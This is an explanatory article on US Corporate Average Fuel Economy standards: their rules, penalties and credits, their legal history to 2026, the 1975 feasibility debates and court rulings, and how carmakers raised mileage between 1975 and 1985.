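# US CAFE fuel-economy standards and the efficiency technology they forced

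## How do the CAFE standards work?

Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards are US federal rules that set a minimum average mileage, in miles per gallon (mpg), for each carmaker's new vehicles in a given model year. A carmaker can sell models that fall below the minimum as long as its more efficient ones raise the average enough. Congress created the standards in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 (EPCA). They have applied to cars since the 1978 model year and to light trucks, the legal category for pickups, vans and most sport utility vehicles, since 1979.

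The CAFE standards were a response to the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, after which the price of crude tripled. Lattanzio, Tsang and Canis (2021), in *Vehicle Fuel Economy and Greenhouse Gas Standards*, a briefing for Congress, report that the average fuel economy of new American cars had already fallen from 15.9 mpg in the 1965 model year to 13.0 in 1973. DieselNet's *USA*, a technical summary of the rules, gives 13.6 mpg for 1974 and says the act aimed to double that figure by 1985.

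U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-163* (1975) required cars to average 18 mpg in 1978, 19 in 1979, 20 in 1980, and 27.5 in 1985 "and thereafter". It gave the Secretary of Transportation until July 1, 1977 to set standards for 1981 through 1984 that made steady progress toward 27.5. Those standards were 22, 24, 26 and 27 mpg.

In practice, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets and enforces the standards on behalf of the Secretary of Transportation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the test programme and calculates each company's average fuel economy.

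### Fleets and test mileage

Cars and light trucks have separate standards. EPCA also divided each company's cars into domestic cars, with at least 75 percent of their cost added in the United States or Canada, and imports. EPA calculates an average for each fleet and treats it as if a separate company had built it. A Detroit firm therefore could not offset the low fuel economy of its large American-built cars by importing small ones from its plants abroad, which is why the United Automobile Workers had lobbied for the split.

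Congress set no figures for light trucks and left those standards to the Secretary. The first ones, for 1979, were 17.2 mpg for two-wheel-drive models and 15.8 mpg for four-wheel-drive models, compared with 19.0 mpg for cars. A company that made fewer than 10,000 cars a year could apply for its own, lower car standard.

CAFE standards use laboratory mileage. EPA combines results from a city driving cycle, which counts for 55 percent, and a highway cycle, which counts for 45 percent. Congress required EPA to use the test procedures from the 1975 model year or others that give comparable results. This kept measurements consistent over decades but left a gap between the official number and what drivers get. According to the Energy Department's Alternative Fuels Data Center, real-world mileage is 20 to 30 percent below the CAFE figure, so a standard of 49 mpg corresponds to about 34 to 39 mpg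 on the road.

Since the 2011 model year, a company's CAFE target has depended on the footprint (wheelbase times track width) of the vehicles it sells, with lower targets for larger vehicles. A figure such as "49 mpg in 2026" is therefore NHTSA's projection of what the whole industry will have to average, based on an assumption about which sizes people will buy. Each company's own target can be higher or lower.

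### Why the average is harmonic

EPCA contains the formula for the average. EPA divides the number of cars of each model by that model's mileage, adds up the results, and divides the company's total output by the sum:

average mpg = N ÷ (n₁/m₁ + n₂/m₂ + …)

Here N is the total number of cars, n₁ is the number of cars of the first model, m₁ is that model's mileage, and so on for the other models. This is a harmonic average, which is lower than the arithmetic average whenever the models' mileages differ.

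If a company builds 50,000 cars that get 20 mpg and 50,000 that get 40 mpg, the ordinary average is 30 mpg. The CAFE formula divides the number of cars in each group by that group's mpg, which gives 2,500 and 1,250. It then divides the total of 100,000 cars by the sum of those figures, 3,750, for an average of 26.7 mpg.

The lower figure is the right one for a law about saving fuel because it reflects how much fuel the cars burn. The 3,750 units are the gallons the fleet uses if every car drives one mile. Over 10,000 miles, a 20-mpg car uses 500 gallons and a 40-mpg car uses 250, for an average of 375 gallons, or 26.7 mpg. If every car got the ordinary average of 30 mpg, each would use only 333 gallons, so using that average would credit the company with fuel savings that never happened.

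Improving the least efficient cars therefore raises the average most. To reach 27.5 mpg, this company could raise its 20-mpg cars to 21 mpg or its 40-mpg cars to 44. It could also leave both models alone and sell about 54,500 of the small car and 45,500 of the large one, perhaps by cutting the price of the small one.

### Penalties and credits

A company that misses a standard breaks the law and owes a civil penalty. Under the 1975 act, the penalty was $5 for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard, multiplied by the number of cars in the fleet. EPA rounds averages to the nearest tenth, so the company in the example averages 26.7 mpg, eight tenths below the standard of 27.5. It owes $40 a car, or $4 million on 100,000 cars.

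That $40 is an average, and the incentive on any particular sale is much larger. Ignoring rounding, one more 20-mpg car would add about $486 to this company's penalty, because it lowers the average used to calculate what the company pays on every other car. One more 40-mpg car would reduce the penalty by about $403. For a company below the standard, the penalty therefore works like a charge on inefficient models and a subsidy for efficient ones, though neither appears on a customer's invoice.

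The 1975 act let the Secretary forgive a penalty only if the company showed that it faced insolvency, showed that an act of God, a strike or a fire had caused the shortfall, or obtained a certificate from the Federal Trade Commission that the full penalty would substantially lessen competition.

The penalty rate barely changed for decades. It was still $5.50 in 2019, according to the timeline in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* (2025), and a 2022 rule raised it to $14 starting with the 2019 model year. The penalty formula is still law, but Congress cut the rate to $0.00 in July 2025, as the current text in Counsel Stack's *Civil penalties* shows.

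A company that beats the standard earns compliance credits. In 1975 Congress counted these in dollars, at the same $5 per tenth of a mile per gallon, and let a company use them to offset a penalty from the year before or the year after. Under the later rules, in OpenJurist's *49 USC 32903*, the number of credits is the number of tenths of a mile per gallon above the standard multiplied by the number of cars. The example company needs 800,000 credits to clear its shortfall, which it would earn by beating the next year's standard by 0.4 mpg on 200,000 cars.

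Companies can now apply credits to any of the three model years before they earned them or the five after. A company that expects to fall short can file a plan to earn the missing credits within the next three years, and NHTSA must approve it unless the agency finds it unlikely to succeed. If a company pays a penalty and later earns credits that cover it, the Treasury refunds the money. These rules make the standard much closer to a moving average over several years than to a yearly requirement.

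The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 (EISA), which restarted the rise in the standards, also expanded the use of credits. A company may transfer credits between its own fleets, though since the 2018 model year these transfers can raise a fleet's average by no more than 2.0 mpg. NHTSA may also let companies sell credits to one another if the total oil savings stay the same. Domestic cars have a separate legal minimum, and a company cannot use bought or transferred credits to meet it.

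### The "maximum feasible" test

Where Congress has not written the number into law, NHTSA has to find one. Its duty is to set the "maximum feasible" average that carmakers can achieve in the model year, and EPCA lists four things it must consider:

- technological feasibility
- economic practicability
- the effect of other federal vehicle standards on fuel economy
- the need of the nation to conserve energy

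The present text of the law, in OpenJurist's *49 U.S.C. § 32902*, keeps the four almost word for word.

The third factor matters because emission controls and safety equipment can reduce mileage by adding weight or making an engine less efficient, and carmakers in 1975 faced several such rules at once. For the 1978 to 1980 model years, Congress provided that if new federal rules in one category (emissions, safety, noise or bumper damage) reduced a company's average by more than half a mile per gallon, NHTSA would lower the company's standard by the excess. The company had to show that it had chosen a reasonable technology to comply with those rules, so that it could not pick a wasteful one and claim the whole loss.

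EPCA assigns no weights to the four factors, so NHTSA's leaders have wide discretion and have set very different standards under the same factors. In 2022 the agency raised the standards by 8 percent a year for 2024 and 2025 and by 10 percent for 2026. In 2024 it raised them again, to a fleet average of 50.4 mpg in 2031, according to the trade publication SEMA News. On September 25, 2026, its administrator signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which rolled the standards back. The agency now expects 34.9 mpg in 2031, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

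Congress put some limits on this discretion. NHTSA must announce a tougher standard at least 18 months before the model year begins, though the law requires no such notice for weakening one. Under the original act, the Secretary could set the car standard for 1985 and later years anywhere from 26.0 to 27.5 mpg, but either House of Congress could block a figure outside that range. NHTSA lowered the 1986 standard to 26.0 mpg, the bottom of the range.

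EISA replaced that range with a required combined average for cars and light trucks of at least 35 mpg by 2020, followed by "maximum feasible" standards for 2021 to 2030. One rule may cover no more than five model years. When NHTSA sets a standard, it may not count on credits, and an older provision forbids it to consider the mileage of electric cars. It must therefore assume that carmakers will meet the standard with vehicles that burn fuel, although electric cars do count toward the average a company achieves.

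Courts can review CAFE rules. The 1975 act let anyone a rule might harm challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

### Technology forcing

A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement that firms cannot meet with the technology they currently sell, set to make them develop or adopt better technology. The gap between the 27.5-mpg standard and the industry's 13.6-mpg average suggests that the standard was technology-forcing, but a company can also raise its average by selling more of the small cars it already makes, as the company in the example did. How much technology an average standard forces depends on how the cost of shifting sales toward small cars compares with the cost of engineering more efficient ones.

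Congress defined the CAFE standard as a "performance standard", which set a minimum average fuel economy without mentioning engines, gearboxes or weight. EPCA made each company report twice a model year on whether it would comply and what steps it was taking, but let the company choose those steps. Other rules prescribe a device, as when safety regulators required seat belts. An inspector can see whether a car has seat belts, but the regulator has to know the right device in advance, and a firm gains nothing under the rule by finding a better one.

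Unlike CAFE, a fuel tax raises the price of every gallon, which gives drivers of both old and new cars a reason to drive less and to buy more efficient vehicles. No one can know in advance what average mileage a given tax will produce. CAFE sets the required average but not the cost of meeting it. It applies only to new vehicles, so its effect spreads slowly as old cars are scrapped. It also makes each mile cheaper for owners of more efficient cars, while a tax makes each mile more expensive.

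### EPA's greenhouse-gas standards

From the 2012 model year until 2026, carmakers also had to satisfy a second, largely overlapping federal programme, which EPA ran under the Clean Air Act. In April 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under that act. In December 2009 EPA formally found that they endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to limit new vehicles' emissions of them.

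Burning a gallon of gasoline produces nearly the same amount of carbon dioxide in any engine, so a limit on carbon dioxide per mile works almost like a fuel-economy standard. The White House told EPA to align its carbon dioxide limits with CAFE, and EPA and NHTSA, which sets the CAFE standards, issued joint rules in 2010 and 2012.

EPA's and NHTSA's rules never matched perfectly. Unlike the law that governs NHTSA, the Clean Air Act does not forbid EPA to consider electric cars when it sets a limit, and it does not restrict each rule to five model years. In the 2012 rule, as Lattanzio and colleagues explain, EPA could set its limits through 2025, while NHTSA could only indicate what it expected to require after 2021.

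EPA withdrew the endangerment finding, along with its vehicle limits, on February 12, 2026. The repeal took effect on April 20 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*). Massachusetts, California and others have challenged it, and the case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). The CAFE standards rest on a different statute, so the repeal did not remove them.

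### Main changes, 1975–2026

| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 1975 | Congress passes EPCA | U.S. Congress |
| Model year 1978 | First car standard: 18 mpg | U.S. Congress |
| Model year 1979 | First light-truck standards | DieselNet |
| Model year 1985 | Car standard reaches 27.5 mpg | DieselNet |
| Model year 1986 | Car standard falls to 26 mpg | DieselNet |
| Model year 1990 | Car standard returns to 27.5 mpg | DieselNet |
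| Fiscal years 1996–2002 | Congress bars any change to the standards | Lattanzio and colleagues |
| Model year 2005 | Light-truck standard starts to rise again | DieselNet |
| December 2007 | Congress passes EISA: at least 35 mpg by 2020 | OpenJurist |
| May 2010 | Joint NHTSA and EPA rule for 2012–2016 | Lattanzio and colleagues |
| October 2012 | Joint rule for 2017–2025 | Lattanzio and colleagues |
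| March 2020 | Agencies cut the yearly rise from about 5 percent to 1.5 | Lattanzio and colleagues |
| 2022 | NHTSA raises the standards for 2024–2026 | NHTSA |
| 2024 | NHTSA sets standards for 2027–2031 | SEMA News |
| July 2025 | Congress cuts the penalty rate to zero | Counsel Stack |
| February 2026 | EPA repeals its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles | Jones |
| September 2026 | NHTSA lowers the standards for 2022–2031 | NHTSA |

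## Did anyone know in 1975 how the target would be met?

In 1975 government engineers could explain in some detail how new cars might average 21 to 23 mpg by 1980. They had much weaker grounds for the 27.5 mpg that Congress required by 1985. Representative Clarence Brown tried to strike the 1985 goal, then 28 mpg, from the House bill, arguing that nobody knew how to achieve it. The House rejected his amendment 284 to 117, according to *Fuel Efficiency Standards* (1975), a scorecard from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group.

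The Senate was not much surer. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported on the Senate bill in *Automobile Fuel Economy and Research and Development Act of 1975* (1975). It took 14 mpg as the average for 1974 models and proposed to raise that by half by 1980 and double it by 1985. The committee had several studies to support the 1980 goal, but it admitted that any standard for 1985 was "somewhat speculative at this point".

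### What the feasibility studies found

The Department of Transportation and EPA sent Congress the main study in October 1974. They estimated that new cars could get up to 63 percent more miles per gallon in 1980 than in 1974, or about 22.8 mpg. They counted on lighter bodies, lower air resistance, better transmissions and smaller, better-tuned engines. They also assumed that compacts and subcompacts would make up 65 percent of sales, a share the committee thought the industry could already build.

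These improvements relied on existing technology. *Technological improvements in automobile fuel consumption* (Coon et al., 1974), a study for the Department of Transportation, reviewed technology available between July 1973 and January 1974. It compared individual changes to engines, transmissions, tires, accessories and bodies with 1973 models, then combined the most promising ones in three paper designs for complete cars.

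In November 1974, the Federal Energy Administration estimated that cars could average up to 21 mpg in 1980 with no change in the mix of sizes, even if the strictest emission limits then in law took effect. Running small-car plants at full capacity would raise the average only to 22 mpg. Most of the expected gain by 1980 therefore came from improving the fuel economy of cars of each size.

The table sets these estimates beside the standards that Congress finally passed, with percentages converted to mpg from the committee's 1974 figure of 14.

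| Estimate or standard | Model year | Average mpg | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' voluntary pledge | 1980 | 19.6 | Five-year freeze on emission and safety rules |
| EPCA standard | 1980 | 20 | Applies to each company |
| Federal Energy Administration | 1980 | Up to 21 | Existing mix of sizes |
| Federal Energy Administration | 1980 | Up to 22 | Small-car plants at capacity |
| Department of Transportation and EPA | 1980 | Up to 22.8 | Every available improvement and more small cars |
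| EPCA standard | 1985 | 27.5 | Applies to each company |
| Rand Corporation | 1985 | Possibly over 30 | Successful research |

The October 1974 study's economists expected a 43 percent improvement in fuel economy to add between $242 and $296 to the price of a car. Over ten years the owner would save more than that on fuel and maintenance, for a net gain of $306 on a subcompact and $1,558 on a luxury car. The committee estimated that carmakers would have to invest about $325 million a year, when they were already spending about $2.5 billion a year on plant and equipment.

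The main technical dispute about 1980 was over emission controls. Carmakers offered their 40 percent improvement only if Congress froze the pollution limits. EPA replied that exhaust limits did not inherently affect mileage, because the effect depended on which controls a company chose. But EPA's administrator accepted that California's stricter limits for 1977 might reduce cars' mileage there by 8 to 24 percent with the technology then available.

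For 1985 the committee had little evidence beyond a written statement from Sorrel Wildhorn of the Rand Corporation, a research institute. Wildhorn thought that standards above 30 mpg might be possible if companies pursued new technology vigorously and the research succeeded. The committee suspected that carmakers might struggle to supply large cars in the 1980s with gasoline engines alone. It reviewed eight alternatives, including diesels, gas turbines, battery cars and hybrids. Most still had serious problems with cost, weight or fuel use, and the committee proposed federal money for prototypes.

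More analysis followed after Congress had written the 27.5 mpg target into law. The Energy Resources Council, a White House body, published a study in 1976, and NHTSA held hearings in 1977 before it set the standards for 1981 to 1984. *Why CAFE Worked*, Greene's review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cites this work as evidence that officials took considerable care to confirm that marketable technology would be ready.

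### What the carmakers told Congress

The Senate committee held hearings on a draft of the bill on November 26 and December 10 and 11, 1974. On the second day, Alan Loofburrow, Chrysler's vice president of engineering, testified that the bill would outlaw most full-size sedans and station wagons, and that within five years the industry would be able to make only subcompacts or even smaller cars. The Cry Wolf Project's *Quote*, part of an advocacy group's collection of business warnings about regulation, cites the printed record of the hearings as the source of his statement.

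General Motors president E.M. Estes made a similar prediction in the trade press in 1975. He said that, "absent a significant technological breakthrough", the largest car to sell in any volume would probably be smaller, lighter and less powerful than the compact Chevrolet Nova, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Energy Policy Conservation Act (CAFE standards) Quotes*. In 1976, once the law was final, Charles Heinen of Chrysler calculated that average weight would have to fall from 4,000 pounds to about 3,200, which would make every car a compact or smaller, according to the Cry Wolf Project.

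Ford's warning that it would have to sell a line of very small cars is the most famous of these statements, but its exact wording is the least certain. Writers usually date it to 1974, but the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS 1995 House Testimony on CAFE* (1995) dates it to 1975. The testimony quotes only a fragment, that the law would "require all sub-compact vehicles", and doesn't name a speaker or a hearing. The Center, a consumer group campaigning for tougher standards, quoted the warning to discredit the industry's later objections.

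Large cars were still on sale when the deadline came. Henderson, in *The Economics of Fuel Economy Standards* (1985), reports that the average large car's engine shrank only slightly, from 312 cubic inches in 1980 to 297 (4.9 litres) in 1984. GM's large cars sold so well that year that the company extended production of small ones to protect its fuel-economy average. According to the Center for Auto Safety, large cars made up 14.3 percent of the fleet in 1975 and 13.6 percent in 1994. These shares don't show how much the cars had changed, because EPA classifies cars by interior room, and a redesigned car could keep the same room with much less metal.

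Estes and Loofburrow were wrong about what Americans would be able to buy. Heinen correctly predicted that cars would have to become much lighter, but they did not all become compacts, as he had expected. Chrysler came closest to its own prediction. It dropped some large models and shrank others, and raised its average fuel economy from 21.7 to 26.1 mpg in a single year, 1981.

The warnings made more sense when applied to the cars of 1975. The Pinto was then Ford's most efficient model. Henderson, a former White House economist who opposed the standards, points out that a Pinto with an automatic transmission would have owed a $500 "gas guzzler" tax in 1985, the amount Congress charged that year on cars getting 20 to 21 mpg. Even if Ford had sold only unimproved automatic Pintos, it would have fallen well short of 27.5 mpg. The companies were wrong to assume that the efficiency of each size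 of car would barely change in ten years.

### Three ways a target can be ahead

A legal target can be hard to meet because no one has invented a way to meet it, because factories are not yet equipped to use a known method on millions of cars, or because too few people want the vehicles that comply. The CAFE target had all three problems, to different degrees.

Known methods fell short only for a company that wanted to keep its cars as heavy as before. Greene cites a calculation that a typical 1975 car, which weighed 4,000 pounds and got 15 mpg, would get 25 mpg with the technology of the mid-1990s. So even ten years after the deadline, engineers could not have raised that car to 27.5 mpg without making it lighter. But Congress allowed carmakers to reduce weight, and it was already well known that lighter cars used less fuel. The League of Conservation Voters wrote in 1975 that the National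 Science Foundation had shown 28 mpg to be feasible "right now". That is hard to believe of the American industry at the time, given the Pinto's mileage.

Mass production was the larger obstacle. Carmakers needed new bodies, engines and transmissions, and the factories to make them, across nearly their whole range. They had begun this work before EPCA passed. GM had announced plans to spend $3 billion on lighter and more efficient vehicles within three years, Ford $2 billion, and Chrysler, the weakest of the three, was expected to spend $500 million. Mass production was mostly what stood in the way of meeting the 1978 to 1980 standards. The same was true of much of the rise to 1985, since companies mainly had to extend the same kinds of improvement to more models.

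The committee also knew that the target required more fuel economy than buyers were demanding. The Department of Transportation had estimated that raising the price of gasoline by 24 cents a gallon would increase the average fuel economy of new cars by only 0.3 mpg in 1980. John Heywood, who directed MIT's automotive laboratory, warned the committee that carmakers could not simply decide how many heavy and light cars they would sell. Lee Iacocca and Henry Ford II complained that Congress had made the problem worse by using EPCA to extend price controls that kept gasoline cheap.

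The final law's 1985 standard was harder on Detroit than the Senate bill's. The Senate committee meant 21 and 28 mpg as averages for the whole industry. Companies that sold small cars would pull the average up, so the minimum for each company could be lower, probably 19.5 to 20 mpg in 1980. EPCA's 20 mpg for 1980 matches that plan. For 1985, however, Congress required 27.5 mpg of every company, so GM and Ford could not rely on other firms' small cars to offset their own large ones.

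The Clean Air Act of 1970 was much further ahead of working technology than CAFE was. It required cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants from new cars by the middle of the decade, when no mass-produced car had a device that could achieve them. In April 1973 GM told EPA that relying on catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gas chemically, carried an "unreasonable risk of business catastrophe". By November GM's president was urging senators to keep the limits strict enough to require converters on many cars. The Senate committee found that 1975 models got about 14 percent better mileage than 1974 models while polluting less. According to the Congressional Record for 1975, the government still had to move the final deadlines from 1975 to 1978. Carmakers could also move toward the CAFE target by improving some models before others, whereas the pollution limits applied to each car.

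### How the law allowed for error

Congress gave carmakers almost a decade to reach 27.5 mpg and made the early steps easy. The industry had offered to reach 19.6 mpg by 1980 in exchange for a freeze on other rules. The standards for 1978 and 1979 were below that figure, and the 1980 standard was only slightly above it.

NHTSA had the difficult job of choosing the annual steps after 1980. Joan Claybrook, who ran the agency from 1977 to 1981, put most of the increase first, requiring companies to achieve 6.0 of the remaining 7.5 mpg by 1983. Early steps gave NHTSA more warning if the final target proved too high, but they gave carmakers less time to replace their factories.

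Henderson objects that the government based these steps on gasoline price forecasts that proved far too high, and then refused to change the steps. The Department of Energy's 1980 forecast for 1984 was off by 34 percent. NHTSA set the standards in 1977, so it could not have based them on that forecast, but the error supports Henderson's more general complaint that the agency left the steps alone after the market had changed.

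The Senate committee's bill allowed for forecasting errors. The Secretary of Transportation could raise or lower the 1985 goal as late as 1982, unless either House objected, and could excuse a company from penalties if buyers unexpectedly chose a different mix of cars. Congress kept a power to amend the target but dropped the excuse for an unexpected sales mix, so under the law as written, a company that misjudged its customers would have to pay penalties.

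### How courts read "maximum feasible"

Gasoline prices fell in the early 1980s and many buyers went back to larger vehicles. GM and Ford missed the car standard for the first time in 1983 and used credits from earlier years to avoid penalties. NHTSA then began to lower standards, and consumer groups sued. The courts had to decide whether a standard could be "maximum feasible" if the agency had lowered it to suit what people wanted to buy.

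*Center for Auto Safety v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1986), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned fuel-economy standards for light trucks. In 1980 NHTSA had set the 1985 truck standard at 21.0 mpg, assuming gasoline would stay expensive and new compact trucks would sell well. In October 1984, at Ford's request, it cut the standard to 19.5 mpg, the most it thought Ford could achieve.

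Technology was a small part of Ford's net loss of 1.5 mpg, according to NHTSA's breakdown. Demand for bigger engines accounted for 0.9 mpg, heavier trucks for 0.5, tuning for performance for 0.2, weaker diesel sales for 0.1 and various other changes for 0.2. Electronic fuel injection, a technical advance, offset 0.4 mpg of these losses.

The consumer groups argued that Congress had meant to force technology and had deliberately refused to excuse companies for a change in their sales mix. The court accepted that the standards were "intended to be technology forcing", but it ruled for NHTSA because "economic practicability" was broad enough to include what customers would accept and Congress had left the balancing to the agency. The court also said that NHTSA could not give so much weight to consumer demand that it ignored the goal of saving fuel, and that a standard with harsh economic consequences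 for the industry would be unreasonable.

The court also upheld a truck standard built around the weakest company, Ford, even though it recognized that such a standard gave GM and Chrysler little reason to do better. EPCA's congressional negotiators had written that NHTSA should not tie a standard to the one manufacturer with the most difficulty, though it should take such difficulties into account. For 1986, NHTSA projected that Ford's trucks could reach 20.4 mpg, GM's 20.6 and Chrysler's 21.5, and then set the standard at 20.0, below all three.

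Two years later, in *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1988), the same court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld NHTSA's decision to lower the 1986 car standard from the 27.5 mpg target to 26.0 mpg. NHTSA had defined an economically practicable standard as one within the industry's financial capability that did not threaten it with "substantial economic hardship". The agency reasoned that by the autumn of 1985, GM and Ford could reach 27.5 mpg only by restricting sales of their larger cars. It predicted that this could reduce sales by hundreds of thousands of cars and eliminate tens of thousands of jobs, and would save at most 0.3 percent of the country's annual gasoline use.

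NHTSA would not lower the standard for companies that had failed to prepare, a condition the court thought essential. The agency found that GM and Ford had made serious plans before the fall in gasoline prices upset them. Without such a condition, the judges wrote, relief for any large company that claimed it could not comply would "completely vitiate the statutory scheme".

Together the two rulings allowed NHTSA to treat "feasible" as what the largest companies could build and sell in the time available, provided they had made an honest effort. The rulings did not require this leniency, so a different administrator could have kept the standard at 27.5 mpg and let GM and Ford use credits or pay fines.

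### Achievable or technology-forcing?

Greene argues that CAFE restrained oil use without serious side effects because the standards could be met with "cost-effective or nearly cost-effective" improvements. The evidence for this is strong for the standards up to 1980, since every government estimate in the table is above 20 mpg. It is weaker for the 1985 standard of 27.5 mpg. Greene was writing in the 1990s, when the outcome was known. *Projected Fuel Savings and Emissions Reductions from Light Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards* (DeCicco, 1995) reports that the average for new cars peaked at 28.6 mpg in 1988. In 1975 nobody had comparable evidence that 27.5 mpg could be reached, and the Senate committee did not claim to have it.

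Others hold that the standards succeeded because they demanded more than carmakers would have chosen. A passage on emission rules in the Congressional Record for 1977 argues that carmakers do only "the technological minimum" unless the law requires a jump to something better. Cars that met California's limits with equipment added to existing engines got 11 percent worse mileage than cars built to the looser federal limits. On this view, a demanding standard makes it worthwhile for carmakers to start a new design instead of patching the old one, as an easy standard encourages them to do.

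The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can force companies to adopt technology without forcing them to invent it. Greene himself thinks carmakers would have been slow to redesign their fleets without a standard, since a company that did so alone would have risked its business on something buyers barely noticed. A standard that applied to every competitor reduced that risk. CAFE was technology-forcing, but mostly because it sped up and widened the use of methods that engineers already understood.

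## How did carmakers raise mileage between 1975 and 1985?

Carmakers raised mileage mainly by building lighter vehicles with smaller engines, and by changing the gearing so those engines ran more efficiently. New cars and light trucks together averaged 13.1 mpg in 1975 and 21.3 mpg in 1985, according to EPA (2026). These figures are estimates for real driving, about 15 percent below the test mileage that counted for CAFE in those years.

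| New cars and light trucks | 1975 | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mpg | 13.1 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| Gallons per 100 miles | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Weight, including a 300-pound load | 4,060 lb | 3,228 lb | 3,271 lb |
| Horsepower | 137 | 104 | 114 |
| Gasoline engine size, cubic inches | 293 | 196 | 189 |
| Front-wheel drive | 5.3% | 25.0% | 47.8% |
| Automatic transmission with lock-up | 0.2% | 18.1% | 54.5% |
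| Five-speed transmission | 1.0% | 12.1% | 19.3% |
| Gasoline fuel injection | 4.1% | 6.0% | 43.0% |
| Diesel engine | 0.2% | 4.3% | 0.9% |

About four-fifths of the reduction in fuel used per mile came by 1980, when most of the devices in the table were still in a minority of new vehicles. The largest one-year gain was from 15.9 mpg in model year 1979 to 19.2 in 1980, as oil prices rose sharply and buyers turned to small cars.

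### Where the fuel goes

A car's fuel use depends on how much energy its wheels need and how much of the fuel's energy reaches them. The wheels need energy to accelerate the car's mass, overcome the tires' resistance, and push air aside, but most of the fuel's energy is lost before it reaches them.

*Increased Automobile Fuel Efficiency* (1982), a study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, gives the energy losses for one 1977 car in EPA's city test. The engine's coolant carried away 42.3 percent of the fuel's energy and the exhaust 22 percent, while only 11.5 percent reached the wheels. A typical engine could convert more than 30 percent of its fuel's energy into useful work at its best combination of speed and load, but in normal driving it averaged 12 or 13 percent.

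Because of that gap, carmakers could save a lot of fuel without a new kind of engine. In gentle driving, a big gasoline engine uses much of its fuel to overcome its own friction and pull air past a nearly closed throttle. A smaller engine, or one turning more slowly, runs closer to its most efficient load.

Savings at the wheels and in the engine also multiply. A car that needs 20 percent less energy to move and delivers 20 percent more of its fuel's energy to the wheels uses a third less fuel.

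### Lighter cars

Average weight fell by a fifth between 1975 and 1980 and then levelled off. A lighter car needs less energy to speed up, wastes less in braking, and flexes its tires less. As a rule of thumb, a car 10 percent lighter uses 6 or 7 percent less fuel if its engine shrinks to match.

In 1975 the average sedan or station wagon weighed 46 pounds more than the average pickup, and most of the heaviest vehicles on sale were large cars. These had long hoods, overhanging trunks and heavy frames, so designers could remove a lot of metal without taking space from passengers. GM's full-size Chevrolets for 1977 were about 600 pounds lighter and about ten inches shorter than the 1976 models, but had as much room inside. A lighter body also needs a less powerful engine and smaller brakes and suspension parts, so designers could reduce the weight of those too.

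By the early 1980s the largest cars had disappeared from the market, and cars in the weight classes below 2,750 pounds briefly made up more than a quarter of it.

Carmakers also saved weight by using stronger steel, aluminium and plastics, and by replacing separate frames with bodies that carried the load themselves. MacKenzie's 2013 MIT doctoral thesis, *Fuel Economy Regulations and Efficiency Technology Improvements in U.S. Cars Since 1975*, estimates that lighter materials and layouts adopted since 1975 had eventually cut the weight of new cars by about 790 kilograms, or 46 percent. Much of that reduction came after 1985, and carmakers used it to offset the weight of larger cars and added equipment.

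### Front-wheel drive

Front-wheel drive saves fuel mostly by saving weight and space. In a conventional 1975 sedan, the engine sat lengthwise and turned a shaft that ran under the floor to the rear axle. A front-wheel-drive car eliminates that shaft and the heavy rear axle. If the engine is also mounted sideways, the hood can be much shorter. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that front-wheel drive helped companies keep interior space as they made cars smaller.

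Citroën had mass-produced front-wheel-drive cars in France since 1934. In 1959 the British Motor Corporation introduced the Mini, a very small car designed by Alec Issigonis that combined front-wheel drive with an engine mounted sideways. By 1975 Americans could buy front-wheel-drive cars from Honda, Volkswagen, Subaru and others. The Honda Civic averaged 28.3 mpg in EPA's data, the best of any 1975 model and more than twice the market average.

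American carmakers had experience with front-wheel drive too, but in the Oldsmobile Toronado and Cadillac Eldorado, which weighed well over two tons and had very large V8 engines. Front-wheel drive did little for mileage unless carmakers also shrank the rest of the car.

Chrysler introduced the first mass-market American subcompacts with front-wheel drive, the Dodge Omni and Plymouth Horizon, for 1978. GM followed with a family of front-wheel-drive compacts for 1980. The share of new cars, excluding light trucks, that had front-wheel drive rose from 6.5 percent in 1975 to 29.7 percent in 1980 and 61.1 percent in 1985.

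Emission rules can't explain the shift to front-wheel drive, because driving the front wheels does nothing to clean the exhaust. Imports had shown that the layout worked and Americans would buy it. According to *Increased Automobile Fuel Efficiency*, how quickly Detroit redesigned its cars depended on the CAFE standards, each company's forecast of demand for small cars, and how much capital it could raise. Whether the standards mattered more than fuel prices, and by how much, is a separate statistical question.

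### Smaller engines

The average gasoline engine shrank by more than a third, from 293 cubic inches (4.8 litres) in 1975 to 189 (3.1 litres) in 1985. Eight-cylinder engines powered well over half of new vehicles in the late 1970s. Their share dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980 as carmakers replaced them with four-cylinder and some six-cylinder engines.

Roughly half of the reduction in engine size between 1975 and 1985 came from lower power, and the rest came from better engineering, which raised output per cubic inch. The average gasoline engine produced 0.47 horsepower per cubic inch in 1975 and 0.60 in 1985. At the 1975 rate, carmakers would have needed about 244 cubic inches to get the 114 horsepower that they got from 189 in 1985.

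Carmakers could make engines only so small, because an underpowered engine accelerates a car poorly and may wear out early under constant heavy load.

### Gears and lock-up

The cheapest improvement was a change in gear ratios, which required no new invention. The final gears between the transmission and the wheels set how many times the engine turns for each turn of the wheels. Carmakers had often chosen ratios for quick acceleration, which made the engine spin faster than necessary on the highway. Lowering the ratio let the engine turn more slowly under a heavier load. *Increased Automobile Fuel Efficiency* credits these changes with "significant gains" by the early 1980s.

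An extra gear serves the same purpose without giving up acceleration, since the driver still has a low gear for pulling away. Most automatic transmissions in 1980 had three speeds. By 1985 the most popular transmission in America was a four-speed automatic with lock-up, and it remained so for 25 years. Five-speed transmissions, nearly all of them manual, reached about a fifth of the market.

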